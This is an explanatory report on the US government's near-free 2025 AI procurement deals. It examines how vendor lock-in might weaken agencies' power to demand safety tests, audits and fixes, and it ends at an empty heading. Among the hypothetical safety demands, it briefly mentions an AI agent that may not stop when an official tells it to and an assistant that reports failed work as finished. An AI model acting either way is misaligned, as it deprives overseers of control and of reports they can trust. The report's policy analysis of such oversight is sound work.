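# Near-free government AI deals and governments' power to demand safety from vendors

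## What are the near-free AI deals, and what could a government ask of the vendors?

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US federal government's central purchasing agency, struck a deal with OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. Any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for a year for one dollar. GSA also announced introductory training, an online community for government users, and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. Within four months Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Perplexity had made similar deals. By the following spring GSA counted about 3.4 million people with access to AI tools through the programme.

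These deals matter for AI safety because a government can use its position as a customer, as well as its power to make laws, to require a developer to submit a model to outside tests or fix a dangerous behaviour. A price near zero might spread a product through the civil service so fast that agencies cannot easily give it up. The vendor could then refuse the government's conditions with less risk of losing the contract.

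### How a federal agency buys software

Federal agencies have long bought commercial software through resellers, which hold a government contract and sell many manufacturers' products under it. That contract is usually a place on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products whose basic terms GSA has already negotiated. Agencies can order from it without running a procurement from scratch. GSA added ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to the Schedule the day before it announced the OpenAI deal, and told AI companies that a listing offered "a trusted path into the federal marketplace".

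Under OneGov, which GSA launched in April 2025, GSA negotiates one government-wide price with the manufacturer, and every agency starts from that price instead of bargaining from scratch. GSA says in *OneGov IT*, the programme's public guide and price list, that it did this because different agencies were paying different rates for identical products. At a webinar covered in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that when each agency buys alone, the government ends up with duplicate purchases, inconsistent terms and less leverage.

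Under OneGov, GSA sets the opening price, but each agency still decides whether to buy and how deeply to build the tool into its work. Agencies place their own orders, mostly through resellers for now, and may negotiate a better deal.

Most OneGov offers are large but ordinary discounts, such as 70% off Adobe's document software. The AI offers of 2025 cut prices to almost nothing.

### What each vendor offered

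Anthropic followed OpenAI within a week. On 12 August GSA (2025) announced the same one-dollar price for Claude and opened the offer to Congress and the courts. Google undercut both on 21 August, at 47 cents, and GSA (2025) welcomed the "vital flexibility" that another supplier would give agencies. In September GSA added Copilot, the assistant inside Microsoft's office software (GSA, 2025), and Meta's Llama models (GSA, 2025). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, joined the same month at 42 cents, which GSA advertised as the lowest price and longest term so far. That price remained the lowest until November, when GSA (2025) announced a price of 25 cents for Perplexity, an AI research tool.

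| Product | Price | Length | Who could buy | What the deal included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | One year; every order ended on 30 September 2026 | Any federal body | Core ChatGPT Enterprise, 60 days of unlimited advanced models, training |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government (Anthropic) | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Civilian executive agencies, Congress, the courts | Haiku and Sonnet models, technical support |
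| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 per agency | 12 months | Federal agencies | Enterprise search, NotebookLM, image and video generation, ready-made AI agents and tools for building more |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Free | Up to 12 months; agencies could opt in until September 2026 | Federal agencies already on Microsoft's G5 licence | Copilot, discounts in later years, workshops |
| Llama (Meta) | Free | No fixed term | All federal departments and agencies | Open models that agencies run themselves, after a GSA check against federal requirements |
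| Grok for Government (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, dedicated engineers, training |
| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | $0.25 per agency | 18 months | Federal agencies | Cited research and drafting, models from several companies, optional links to agency files and email |

GSA has consistently said that the OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity deals are priced per agency, but accounts differ on whether Anthropic's $1 covered a whole agency or a single user. GSA announced the Anthropic deal at $1 per agency, then listed it in August 2026 at "$1 per User", while Anthropic described it to public-sector customers as a "$1/month" offer. The best evidence is the order guide from Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the deal. The guide, *GSA OneGov Initiative*, lists the price as "per organization", which agrees with GSA's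 original announcement. The price was therefore almost certainly per agency, and the "per User" entry looks like a mistake. "Agency" can also mean units of different sizes, since xAI's 42-cent price covers every federal employee in a department, agency or bureau.

Whether a deal charges per user or per agency matters more than the amount it charges. Claude for Government normally costs $60 per seat per month, so an agency with 10,000 staff would pay Anthropic $7.2 million a year. At a dollar per user, it would pay $10,000. At a dollar per agency, it would pay one dollar regardless of the number of accounts, so it would have no budgetary reason to limit them to the staff who need them. Software contracts often include a "true-up", a periodic recount of users followed by a bill for the extra ones. Carahsoft told agencies in its guide to the ChatGPT offer that there would be no true-up.

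Agencies got the entry-level product for the dollar. Carahsoft's guide for Claude limited the offer to the "Haiku and Sonnet base models", Anthropic's small and mid-sized lines, although GSA had advertised frontier models. OpenAI's "unlimited" advanced use meant 100 million credits for the first 60 days, after which an agency bought more. OpenAI also sold support and training packages at prices that rose with the number of users. xAI's deal let agencies upgrade to paid subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP, the US programme that reviews the security of cloud services before federal agencies rely on them. Microsoft offered Copilot free only to agencies already paying for one of its premium licences.

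ChatGPT subscriptions did not renew automatically, which makes the deal look less like a trap, since an agency that did nothing would lose the service rather than receive a bill. The fixed end date also meant that an agency joining late had less time to get used to the product. Anthropic's deadline was less firm. An earlier version of Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative* listed the end of access as 10 August 2026, and the later version listed it as 30 September.

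Llama differs from the rest because Meta was already giving the models away. Meta noted in *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) that the arrangement "required no procurement negotiations". An agency can download an open model, run it on computers it controls and keep running it regardless of what Meta later charges for other products. GSA listed less reliance on closed providers among the benefits.

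OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their promotional prices with discounted rates per token, the unit of text a model reads or writes. As of late November 2026, GSA's purchasing page *Buy SI*, which calls AI "super intelligence", still listed Google, xAI and Perplexity at their original prices of under a dollar per agency.

### Take-up, and what the savings figure measures

In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, told a conference that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products. Those orders brought "availability" to about 3.4 million people, according to Government Executive's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). Smeltzer named the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State among the buyers. In April MeriTalk reported that 70 government organisations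 were taking part in OneGov, including 16 of the large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers. By September GSA said that roughly 3.5 million federal employees had access.

The figure of nearly 3.4 million is safer to read as the number of people with access to the AI tools than as the number who use them. MeriTalk called them "users", while Smeltzer, with almost the same number, spoke of availability. When a department places a per-agency order, its whole staff can gain access on the same day, including people who will never log in. Figures for actual use are scarcer and lower. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government, which includes many people outside the federal deal. USAi, GSA's own platform for trying out different companies' models, had several thousand federal users in roughly its first nine months, according to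 Government Executive. People who never open their accounts form no habits around the tools and store no work in them, so 3.4 million is closer to a ceiling on how many people could have become dependent than to an estimate of how many have.

The savings figures also need to be read with care. In April 2026, GSA reported total savings of $1.1 billion in *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*. By August the total had reached about $1.62 billion, including $1.4 billion from limited-time AI discounts, as Smeltzer said in Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). The AI offers therefore account for more than four-fifths of OneGov's claimed savings.

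GSA explained its method in a statement to Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). For each purchase it can match to a OneGov discount, it calculates:

saving = (commercial list price − price paid) × quantity

GSA then adds savings that vendors report where it has no transaction data. It calls the result "estimated cost avoidance", an accurate term for the money agencies would have spent had they bought the same quantity at list price. Few would have done so. Faced with $60 a seat, the agency of 10,000 in the example above might have bought 500 seats, bargained for a discount, or bought nothing. The vendor also sets the list price, which affects the size of the saving. The total may also miss some savings, since some agencies might have used OneGov prices to bargain on their own contracts without GSA's involvement, according to Smeltzer.

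The $1.4 billion figure is more useful as a rough measure of the discount that vendors can withdraw, about $400 for each of 3.5 million people. Smeltzer said in August that OneGov prices "will eventually increase".

### Why both sides wanted the deals

Speed was the reason officials gave most often. The White House's AI Action Plan called for faster adoption of AI across government, and nearly every GSA announcement cites the plan. Stanton gave a more practical reason in September 2026, saying that agencies had wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Smeltzer added that staff who can use a tool during the working day find out whether it helps. This makes sense, because an agency that has tested four assistants on its own work knows far more about what to buy than one that has only watched sales presentations. It can also make the vendors compete for its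 business.

The other official argument is pooled buying power. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, credited the first year's savings to "the power of buying at scale". That explains the Adobe discount well enough, since a manufacturer will cut its price per licence if it expects to sell many more licences. But it doesn't explain a price of one dollar per agency. At that price the vendor earns almost nothing however many people sign up, and each user takes computing power to serve, so the vendor's return has to come from somewhere else.

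Vendors mostly described the deals as public service. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to put AI "in the hands of the people serving our country", and Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, spoke of removing barriers. The vendors also priced the deals with later sales in view, as is ordinary for free software trials. The offers included paid upgrades and second-year discounts from the start. A year later, an OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the programme had helped agencies "plan for continued use" and that the company was working to expand it.

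The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed how agencies acquire AI and found that in some cases industry introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirement for them. An agency that has not worked out what it needs a tool to do has probably not worked out what the tool must never do either, so it is poorly placed to set safety conditions.

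### Switching costs, lock-in and safety leverage

A switching cost is everything a buyer must spend or lose to change supplier, including staff time and disruption. The price of the rival product is often the smaller part. Google's deal let federal workers build their own AI agents, which an agency would have to rebuild elsewhere if it left Google. Claude and Perplexity can connect to an agency's files, and an agency that switched would have to set up and secure those connections again. Staff also get used to a tool. Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, told the same webinar that having to destroy a Claude account full of projects would make her weep.

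Lock-in occurs when a buyer stays with a supplier only because switching would cost too much. Suppose a rival assistant would be worth $1 million more to an agency over the life of a contract, but moving to it would cost $3 million in retraining and rebuilt systems. The agency is locked in if it stays to avoid that cost. High renewal rates alone are weak evidence of lock-in, because agencies that like the product renew too.

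Safety leverage is a buyer's ability to get a vendor to accept evaluations, audits or changes to a model that the vendor would not otherwise accept. In practice it comes down to whether a government can make demands like these and get a yes:

- Run our tests on your model. A government laboratory might want to know whether a model will help an intruder break into a network, or whether an AI agent stops when an official tells it to. The testers need access, preferably before release, and sometimes to a version without its usual safeguards. The vendor gives up staff time, risks delay and may get an embarrassing result.
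- Let an auditor inspect your records. A test shows how a model behaves on the day of the test. Incident reports, access logs and unpublished internal evaluations show what happened the rest of the year. Vendors worry here about trade secrets and legal liability.
- Change or withdraw this behaviour. An agency might find that its assistant reports a job as finished when one step has failed, and ask for a fix, or for the previous version until a fix exists. This can be the most expensive request of all, because a vendor normally serves the same model to many customers. It must then change the product for everyone or maintain a separate version for one buyer.

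The definition covers only what a vendor "would not otherwise accept", so a vendor that already planned to run the tests has conceded nothing. Carahsoft's guide advertised the ability to tailor ChatGPT's behaviour "to agency objectives", but a setting that comes with the product is not evidence of leverage.

For the closed products, GSA's 2025 announcements covered price, training, support and security. None mentioned a government right to test the model, audit the vendor or order a change, though the contracts themselves may have said more. GSA's stated policy for OneGov is to adopt commercial terms wherever possible and limit government-only requirements to those that are "truly essential", which leaves open whether audits and evaluations qualify. GSA was willing to make demands about model behaviour. When it added the three chatbots to the Schedule, it said it was looking for models with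 "freedom from ideological bias". It has since written some rights over AI products into a standard contract term, the GSA AI clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026.

Llama is again different because it is an open model. An agency with its own copy can test it as often as it likes and retrain it to remove a behaviour without asking Meta. The agency would still need Meta's cooperation to see how the company trained the model.

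A promotional price also changes the source of the government's leverage. A vendor has no reason to fear losing a one-dollar payment, but it could lose the paid contract that might follow and the standing that comes from serving the government. The threat to withhold those is only as credible as the agency's ability to do without the vendor.

In a March 2026 paper on the promotional prices, quoted by FedScoop, Tillipman wrote that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." Applying that warning to safety would need separate evidence that agencies have leverage over safety now and that they will lose it at renewal.

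The claim that cheap entry creates lock-in could be true without the claim that lock-in weakens a government's power to demand safety, and vice versa. The first would gain support if agencies that signed up for a dollar stayed with a vendor they would rather have left, or paid a price they would have refused as new customers. Showing the second would require cases in which a government dropped or softened a safety demand because it could not do without the supplier. A locked-in agency might still get its audit because a statute or the original contract requires one, while an agency that could easily leave might be refused one because every rival refuses too.

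## How can a one-dollar price turn into dependence, and dependence into weaker safety demands?

A vendor can afford to sell below cost if it expects that leaving will later be expensive for the buyer. Economists have studied such pricing since the 1980s, in markets from bank accounts to mainframe computers, and their simplest model explains much of what looks odd about a one-dollar AI contract. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) traces switching costs to investments that a buyer makes for one particular seller and would have to repeat for any other. If an agency trains 10,000 people on Claude, only the Claude-specific part of that training is a switching cost, because their general skills in using AI would carry over to another vendor's product.

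### Why a vendor would sell below cost

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) set out the model with two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods. Serving the buyer costs a seller c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Once the buyer has chosen a seller, switching would cost it S. Neither seller can commit in advance to a second-period price.

It is easiest to start at the end. In the second period, the rival will go as low as its own cost, c₂, to win the buyer over. Switching would therefore cost the buyer c₂ plus S in total, and the seller it already has can charge anything up to that amount and keep the contract:

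second-period price = c₂ + S

That gives the incumbent a profit of S. Both sellers can see this profit coming, so in the first period each will take a loss to be the one who collects it. The bidding stops when the loss equals the later profit:

first-period price = c₁ − S

The opening discount therefore equals the switching cost. Suppose serving a department costs a vendor $3 million a year and switching vendors would cost the department $3 million. Competition pushes the first year's price down to zero, and the second year's price rises to $6 million.

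The department pays $6 million over the two years, the same as if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer stress this point and add that the low opening price is not predatory. In the simplest case, then, a one-dollar deal works like a loan that the agency repays through a higher price the next year.

The loan can still turn out badly for the buyer. A price cannot easily fall below zero, so if S is larger than the cost of serving the agency, the vendor keeps some of the later profit unless it passes that profit to the buyer in another form. The free training and dedicated engineers in some OneGov deals may do this. Farrell and Klemperer also point out that very low introductory prices can attract customers who will never buy at full price, and that buyers tend to buy too much in the cheap period and too little in the expensive one. In government, the officials who benefit from the cheap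 year may also not be the ones who have to find the money later.

A price near zero does not prove that switching costs are high, since a vendor might also want publicity or a good relationship with an administration that was promoting AI. But the model explains why several vendors would undercut one another at prices too low to cover their computing costs.

According to Klemperer, the pattern of bargains followed by high prices is clearest when sellers can charge new and locked-in customers differently, as they can when they negotiate each price individually. Federal AI buying partly fits this description. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected vendors to analyse each customer's usage during the promotional period when setting renewal prices. He welcomed this as a move to prices based on evidence. The same records would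 also give a vendor a fair idea of which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

GSA's practice of negotiating one price for the whole government helps protect locked-in agencies from price increases, because a vendor that still wants to win new agencies has to keep that price attractive. OpenAI's follow-on deal, for example, gives every agency a 50% discount for 27 months. But a vendor that can't raise the price can still refuse to concede on the contract's other terms.

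### From price to safety terms

Farrell and Klemperer note in passing that a seller can exploit locked-in customers with low quality just as well as with high prices. They add that fixing the price in advance does not easily solve the problem if quality is hard to write into the contract. Safety terms are hard to write in advance because an agency can hardly list every test it will want to run on models that do not exist yet, even if it can agree on a price per token for 27 months.

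The same arithmetic can be extended to a safety demand with three more quantities:

- v is what the demand is worth to the agency.
- k is what it would cost the vendor to comply.
- m is the profit, or margin, that the vendor would lose if the agency left.

Suppose a rival already offers what the agency wants at the same price. The agency's threat to leave is credible only if v is greater than S, because otherwise the agency would lose at least as much as it gained by leaving. The vendor will give in to a credible threat only if k is less than m.

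Suppose an agency wants to run its own tests on each new version of a model before its staff start using it. In this example, all the figures are invented. The tests are worth $2 million to the agency (v) and would cost the vendor $1 million in staff time and delay (k). The vendor would lose $4 million if the agency left (m).

| Situation | Switching cost S | Would the agency leave if refused? | Result |
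|---|---|---|---|
| The agency has only just started | Near zero | Yes, it would gain about $2m | The vendor spends $1m to keep $4m |
| The agency has built its work around one tool | $3m | No, it would lose $1m overall | The vendor refuses |
| The agency has done the same but already uses a second tool | $0.5m | Yes, it would gain $1.5m | The vendor spends $1m to keep $4m |

When S is $3 million, the agency goes without tests that are worth twice what they cost, because the vendor knows the agency will stay anyway. The agency could still offer to pay for the tests. Any price between $1 million and $2 million would leave both sides better off, so lock-in might make the agency pay for tests it would otherwise have got for free, rather than go without them. This works only if the agency has the money and the vendor is willing to sell. A vendor might be more willing to sell a round of testing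 than an audit that could expose it to lawsuits.

A vendor can exploit an agency's switching cost only once, by charging more or by refusing demands. If switching would cost $3 million and the vendor already charges $3 million more than a rival would, the agency loses nothing by leaving, and any further grievance could make it go. If GSA has held the price down to the rival's level, the vendor can refuse demands worth up to $3 million before the agency would leave. A low price without good safety terms may therefore leave an agency less able to demand safety than a high price would.

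Even an agency that can easily leave may lack the power to demand safety. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, the vendor's second-period profit is S, so when S is near zero the vendor has little reason to spend $1 million to keep the agency. The $4 million in the example has to come from elsewhere, such as later contracts or the reputation that government work gives the vendor with other customers. Some demands also cost more than any one customer is worth. If changing a model's behaviour for everyone would cost the vendor $10 million, it would refuse this agency whether S was zero or $3 million.

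The agency's valuation, v, may also be too low from the public's point of view. If a test mainly protects people outside the agency, v leaves out most of the benefit, while the agency's budget bears all of S. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows why a customer might have to demand safety work that a vendor would not do unprompted. It models a single AI provider that sells to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The provider can recover only part of the value of its safety work through negotiated fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the market as a whole. The model covers everyday failures and leaves out catastrophic risks.

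### What ties an agency to an AI assistant

The size of S depends heavily on how an agency uses the product. Many federal workers use AI by typing questions or pasting documents into a chat window. This creates only weak technical ties, because rival chat windows look much alike and a saved prompt is plain text that a person can copy from one to another. Projects are harder to move because they combine files, instructions and past conversations in a form specific to one product.

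Each person loses little, but the losses add up across a department. If 10,000 employees each lost five hours to moving their files and learning a new tool, and an hour of their time cost $60, the department would lose $3 million. That is enough to defeat the safety demand in the example, even with no technical barrier to switching.

An agent built on a vendor's programming interface is much harder to replace. It might read incoming applications, look up records in an agency database and draft a decision. Its developers will have adjusted the instructions to suit one model, connected it to other systems and given it permission to act in them. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) describes how such systems also collect small adaptations that nobody wrote down because they were meant to be temporary. Cloud companies also commonly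 charge "egress fees" for taking data out, and *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* (Eyre) lists these fees among the causes of lock-in.

Security approval adds to the cost in both cases, though more for an agent that can change records than for a chat window that only reads what staff paste into it. Costa (2026) notes in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* that an organisation has to review security, read model documents and negotiate a data agreement separately for each AI company it uses. FedRAMP can do some of this work once for the whole government, but each agency still has to approve its own use.

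An agency that changes vendors also has to test the new model on its own work. Carvao, in an article on how federal agencies choose AI vendors, points out that changing vendors may affect what a system detects, downplays or misses when it summarises documents or compares proposals. An agency that tested its first model carefully has more work to repeat than one that never tested, so good safety practice can make it harder to leave a vendor. The agency can reduce this work by keeping its test cases in a form that runs on any model.

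The loss of skill is the slowest tie to form. An article in Lawfare describes AI as a second wave of contracting out, in which privately developed systems replace both public employees and the private employees who took over their work in the first wave. An agency with no one left who can do a job by hand can still switch AI vendors, but it can't stop using AI while it waits for a dangerous fault to be fixed. If every vendor refuses the same safety demand, the agency can only threaten to stop using AI, and the loss of skill makes that threat very hard to carry out.

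Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who warned that agencies would lose their leverage at renewal, thinks habit matters more than technical ties. She told the webinar covered by FedScoop that "most people just stay with whatever it is" because switching is such a pain. She thinks the promotional deals may not create traditional technical lock-in to a single product, but that behavioural lock-in already exists. She argues in her March 2026 paper that the nominal price makes a deal sound "exciting and low risk", while the running costs, dependence and loss of bargaining power come later. By then, an agency that wants to leave has to undo months of habits built around the tool.

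Some evidence supports the habit effect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had switched to it from a competitor. Habit may explain only part of that gap, since people who have left one chatbot may be harder to please.

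Tillipman's diagnosis fits the chat window that most agencies got for their dollar. It will fit less well as agencies build AI agents, which have much stronger technical ties to the vendor. Some of the habit also comes from using AI in general, and a worker could take that to a rival product. Nobody has yet published a measurement of how many hours a federal department would lose by changing assistants, which would help more than anything else in determining how large S is.

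Other critics have put less weight on habit. Within weeks of the first one-dollar deals, Edwards (2025) argued in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that the deals were about power rather than price, because the government could come to rely on two private companies even when those companies suffered breaches or failures. In a companion article, Tillipman (2026) argues that even before any lock-in, the government fails to secure adequate audit rights and transparency when it buys AI through ordinary commercial routes. If an agency never asked for an audit while it was free to leave, dependence is not the reason it lacks one.

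### Do rival tools keep the cost of leaving low?

GSA made deals with many vendors at once, and, as Costa notes, an agency could take any or all of them. This is the strongest reason to doubt the lock-in story, but having many rivals does not by itself make it easy to leave a vendor. Farrell and Klemperer discuss a model by the economist Curtis Taylor in which three or more sellers compete hard for any customer who is willing to move, yet each still profits from the customers it already has. Competition makes the alternative cheaper, but the customer still bears the switching cost, S. An agency can reduce S by having a second tool that is already approved and connected, and that its staff already know how to use. During the promotional year, agencies could get one cheaply.

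Private companies have taken that opportunity. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report a survey of 100 executives at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. In January 2026, 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more families of models; less than a year earlier, the figure was 68%. Okta, which runs login systems for businesses, examined access records from more than 20,000 organisations and found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform by June 2026. Of the individuals Awan and colleagues surveyed, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, also commonly use several models at once.

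Replacing a vendor is much rarer than adding one. Costa cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which only 11% of enterprise teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used. In a survey by the software company Dataiku, 55% of chief information officers said they had switched language models at least once, mostly to save money. These figures are compatible because the first survey covers switches in a single year and the second covers any switch an organisation has ever made.

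Satisfied customers also stay, so the experience of those who tried to leave is more useful evidence. Flanigan reports that 89% of 542 American executives surveyed in early 2026 believed they could change AI vendor within four weeks. Two-thirds had tried to migrate between AI platforms, but only 42% of those said it had gone smoothly. The rest said it had failed or had taken far more effort than they expected. Flanigan was writing for Zapier, which sells software for connecting business tools and so gains if migration looks difficult, but the gap between confidence and experience is too wide to dismiss. If government officials are as optimistic as these executives, they will overestimate the strength of their threat to leave.

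Counting vendors also overstates an agency's leverage over safety, because a second tool adds leverage only if it can do the first tool's job. Costa argues that companies buy from several AI developers because each is best at something different, and Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in general chatbots and Anthropic ahead in software development. An agency that writes its letters with ChatGPT and its code with Claude has two vendors but may be locked in to both.

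Some companies have made it easier to switch AI vendors. Costa describes how JPMorgan gave more than 200,000 employees a single portal designed to work with different outside models, so that the bank would not be "beholden to any one model provider". Staff can keep using the same portal when the bank changes the model behind it, so their habits are much less of an obstacle to switching. GSA's USAi platform could do something similar for federal agencies if many more of their staff used it.

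AI also makes some parts of switching vendors cheaper. A coding agent can rewrite an agency's software to work with another vendor's interface, translate its prompts, and run the old and new versions side by side on the same cases. These tasks make custom agents expensive to move, so the technical part of S should keep falling as AI takes them on. AI is less help in getting an official to sign a security approval or persuading 10,000 people to give up a tool they like. If the technical costs fall and the others do not, Tillipman's emphasis on habit will seem more justified over time.

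### Could switching costs lower prices?

Economists do not all agree that switching costs hurt buyers. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, found that switching costs can lower prices. A seller has an incentive to charge loyal customers more, but also an incentive to cut its price to attract new customers, who are likely to stay. If loyalty is fairly weak, the second incentive can outweigh the first. Cabral (2008), in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices*, argued that this result is fairly general when switching costs are low. Fabra and Garcia, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, concluded that switching costs should cause concern only in concentrated markets.

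How far this applies to government AI depends on what kind of market it resembles. Dubé and colleagues tested their model on packaged goods that households buy often and can easily switch between. Large contracts seem to work differently. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied what happened when American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers if they changed phone company. AT&T and MCI cut their prices, most of all on larger contracts, which suggests that the biggest customers had been the most locked in. Farrell and Klemperer also cite a study by the economist Shane Greenstein of federal agencies' mainframe purchases in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons why that vendor might have suited them. A department with custom AI agents is closer to those agencies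 than to a household buying groceries, while a department that uses only a chat window falls somewhere in between.

Even if AI prices follow the more hopeful pattern, safety terms may not. Sellers cut prices to attract new customers because those customers compare prices. Far fewer of them are likely to compare how readily each vendor accepts outside tests, so vendors have less reason to improve those terms.

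## What did earlier free software do to US agencies?

In 2021 Microsoft gave federal agencies up to a year of its advanced security software for free and sent consultants to install it. Microsoft internally called this the White House Offer. It is the closest precedent for the one-dollar AI deals, and because the free periods ended years ago, there is some evidence of what agencies did when they had to start paying.

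Most of what is publicly known about the offer comes from a 2024 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. The investigation draws on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who worked on the offer, most of them anonymous, and on some of the company's documents. At least one of the eight now works for a competitor. Microsoft disputes the motives they describe but has confirmed the free upgrades and consulting.

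### The White House Offer

In late 2020 investigators discovered the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from several agencies, including the one that looks after America's nuclear weapons. Many federal employees were using G3, the cheaper of two Microsoft licences for government. The tools that might have alerted agencies to the intrusion came only with G5, which cost nearly 60% more at retail prices.

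Microsoft's salespeople had tried for years to sell G5 to agencies, with little success. Officials thought it was too expensive, and they already paid other companies for some of the same protection. After the attack, Microsoft offered agencies a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating intrusions. Fewer agencies accepted than the company had hoped. Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, called this a "lesson learned".

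The White House then asked Microsoft for something to announce at a cybersecurity summit in August 2021. It wanted the company to add its advanced security tools to the licences that agencies already had. An executive told ProPublica that giving the tools away permanently was a nonstarter. Instead, Microsoft offered them free for up to a year, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services to help agencies improve their security.

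Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said agencies often don't use free software because installing it and retraining staff is such a nuisance. This time Microsoft sent consultants to install its software. One proposal called for them to have desks and phones inside the agency and access to its network, so they could set up the software and train staff to use it.

Microsoft's sales teams planned from the start for the end of the free period. Wes Anderson, the vice president who oversaw the teams that worked with the Defense Department, asked for forecasts of which customers would become paying G5 users, according to three people who worked in sales. "It was explicit that this was the end game," one former sales leader said. Microsoft replied that companies in nearly every industry make forecasts.

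Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by cancelling rival security products, since G5 made them redundant. Employees called this the "take-out" strategy. Sondhi said a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen or more vendors, and executives at two security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, said they had lost federal business. The sales teams also expected G5 customers to buy products that ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which charges for the storage and computing power a customer uses.

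The plan worked. According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, moved to paid G5 licences when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. Sondhi said many civilian agencies did the same, though nobody has published a count.

### Were the agencies locked in?

The Defense Department had refused for years to pay for G5, but it paid after a year's free trial. Lock-in could explain the change, but so could security concerns. SolarWinds had shown that the department's existing protection might not be good enough, and in May 2021 President Biden ordered all agencies to strengthen their defences. The department told ProPublica that it had tested products from several vendors, which it would not name, and that the upgrade was "crucial" to its security goals. John Sherman, its chief information officer at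 the time, said "we knew it worked", which the department could have learned from the free trial.

The Advanced Audit trial helps to separate these explanations. Like the later offer, it was free and came after SolarWinds, yet relatively few agencies took it up. The later offer had White House backing and covered more products, but the former salespeople thought the consultants made the difference. If agencies needed outside help to install the software, removing it would also have taken a lot of work. By then, some had cancelled the products they would have gone back to.

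Every Defense Department customer converted. If leaving had been easy, at least one might have gone back to G3 and a rival's tools. This would be stronger evidence of lock-in if each military branch had decided independently, which ProPublica's account does not establish. Lock-in and a real improvement in security probably each explain part of the result.

Microsoft said its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent request from the administration. Faehl added that agencies could use other vendors, that Microsoft had no guarantee they would buy the licences, and that customers kept the upgrades because they performed well. A White House official called the offer a voluntary commitment for which "Microsoft alone was responsible", and said each agency had decided for itself to accept it.

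Microsoft also said that the White House had reviewed the deal for competition problems. Tim Wu, then Biden's adviser on competition, said he had only a short, informal call with the company and approved nothing. Microsoft then withdrew its statement. Some procurement lawyers think the free products and services may have broken federal rules, which Microsoft denies.

### Did the government lose leverage over security?

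The White House Offer began when the administration demanded better security in the licences that agencies already paid for. The timing was good, because a Microsoft flaw had just contributed to a major breach and Senator Ron Wyden was urging the government to "reevaluate its dependence on Microsoft" before awarding it more contracts. Even so, the administration got the security tools for only a year.

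The government's dependence on Microsoft probably weakened its bargaining position, since Microsoft had little reason to fear that it would give up Windows and Office over the refusal. Microsoft may also have refused because including the tools permanently would have meant giving up the extra G5 revenue from one of its largest customers. Either way, the government depended on Windows and Office long before the free upgrade, so the refusal doesn't show that a free offer reduces a government's leverage.

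Later events are more suggestive. In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited Microsoft's security lapses to break into the email accounts of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body, investigated the attack, blamed avoidable errors by Microsoft and pressed the company to overhaul its security culture. Microsoft promised to put security "above all else". In May 2024, Wyden and Senator Eric Schmitt complained that the Defense Department was increasing its dependence on Microsoft instead of spreading its business among several vendors.

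The government therefore got a promise from a supplier it could not easily leave, but it did so by criticising the company in public, not by making the promise a condition of further purchases. Microsoft seems to have lost little federal business over the breaches, which weakens any future threat to buy elsewhere. Agencies may also have believed that rival products were no safer. The federal security review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for government, is a more direct test of whether dependence on a vendor can defeat a safety demand.

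### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

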